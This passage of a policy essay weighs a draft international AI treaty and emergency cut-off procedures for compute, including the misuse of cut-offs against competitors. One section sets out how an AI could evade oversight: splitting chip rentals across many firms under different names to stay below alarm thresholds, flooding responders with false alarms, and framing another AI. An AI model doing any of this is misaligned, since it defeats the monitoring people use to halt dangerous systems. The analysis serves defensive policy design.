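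These rules provide deadlines, inspectors and a way to act before everyone agrees. They would also protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum, which matters if the best evidence is inside a company. But the council would start with two members, the United States and China, and both would have to approve an inspection, so either could block inspections of its own data centers. Even with approval, 24 hours is long enough to send the weights elsewhere. Inspectors could search vehicles leaving the site during that time, but they couldn't check all the data leaving by cable.

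The draft is also mainly about training. Scher and colleagues would let existing models keep running, and they acknowledge that controls on running a dangerous model would have to be more invasive. One copy of the large open model in the earlier estimate needs 16 H100 chips, which is the most the draft would allow without monitoring. Scher and colleagues also concede that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

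### Abuse, and an AI that learns the rules

Any procedure that makes a cut-off easier also makes the cut-off easier to misuse against a competitor or an unwelcome service. Requiring several signatures, publishing the reasons afterward and charging a dishonest accuser for the damage would all help prevent misuse. So would a rule that only something the AI did on a supplier's machines, not an opinion it expressed, can trigger a cut-off. These protections are weakest where one government appoints everyone who signs.

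An AI could also learn the trigger and stay below it. If each firm raised an alarm at 500 chips, an AI could rent 499 from each of 58 firms and run about 1,800 copies. Firms could catch this by adding up each customer's rentals across firms, but they would have to share customer records, and the AI could use a different name at each firm. Secret or random checks are harder to avoid, but they also make it harder for a wrongly accused customer to defend itself. A trigger the AI avoids still does some good if, for example, the AI doesn't attack other customers when an attack would trigger a halt.

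An AI could also set off false alarms until responders stopped taking them seriously, which is plausible when nine in ten alarms are already false. Or it could plant evidence against a different AI. Both are reasons to keep people involved in any halt that goes beyond a brief suspension.

A danger can also happen to stay just short of an automatic trigger. In February 2021, the Texas grid's frequency fell to 59.302 hertz, and relays would have begun disconnecting customers at 59.3. Operators ordered the cuts themselves when the grid was minutes from a collapse that could have blacked out most of the state. An AI protocol would need someone authorized to order a halt when no trigger has fired, even though that brings back some of the delay and risk of abuse that automatic triggers avoid.
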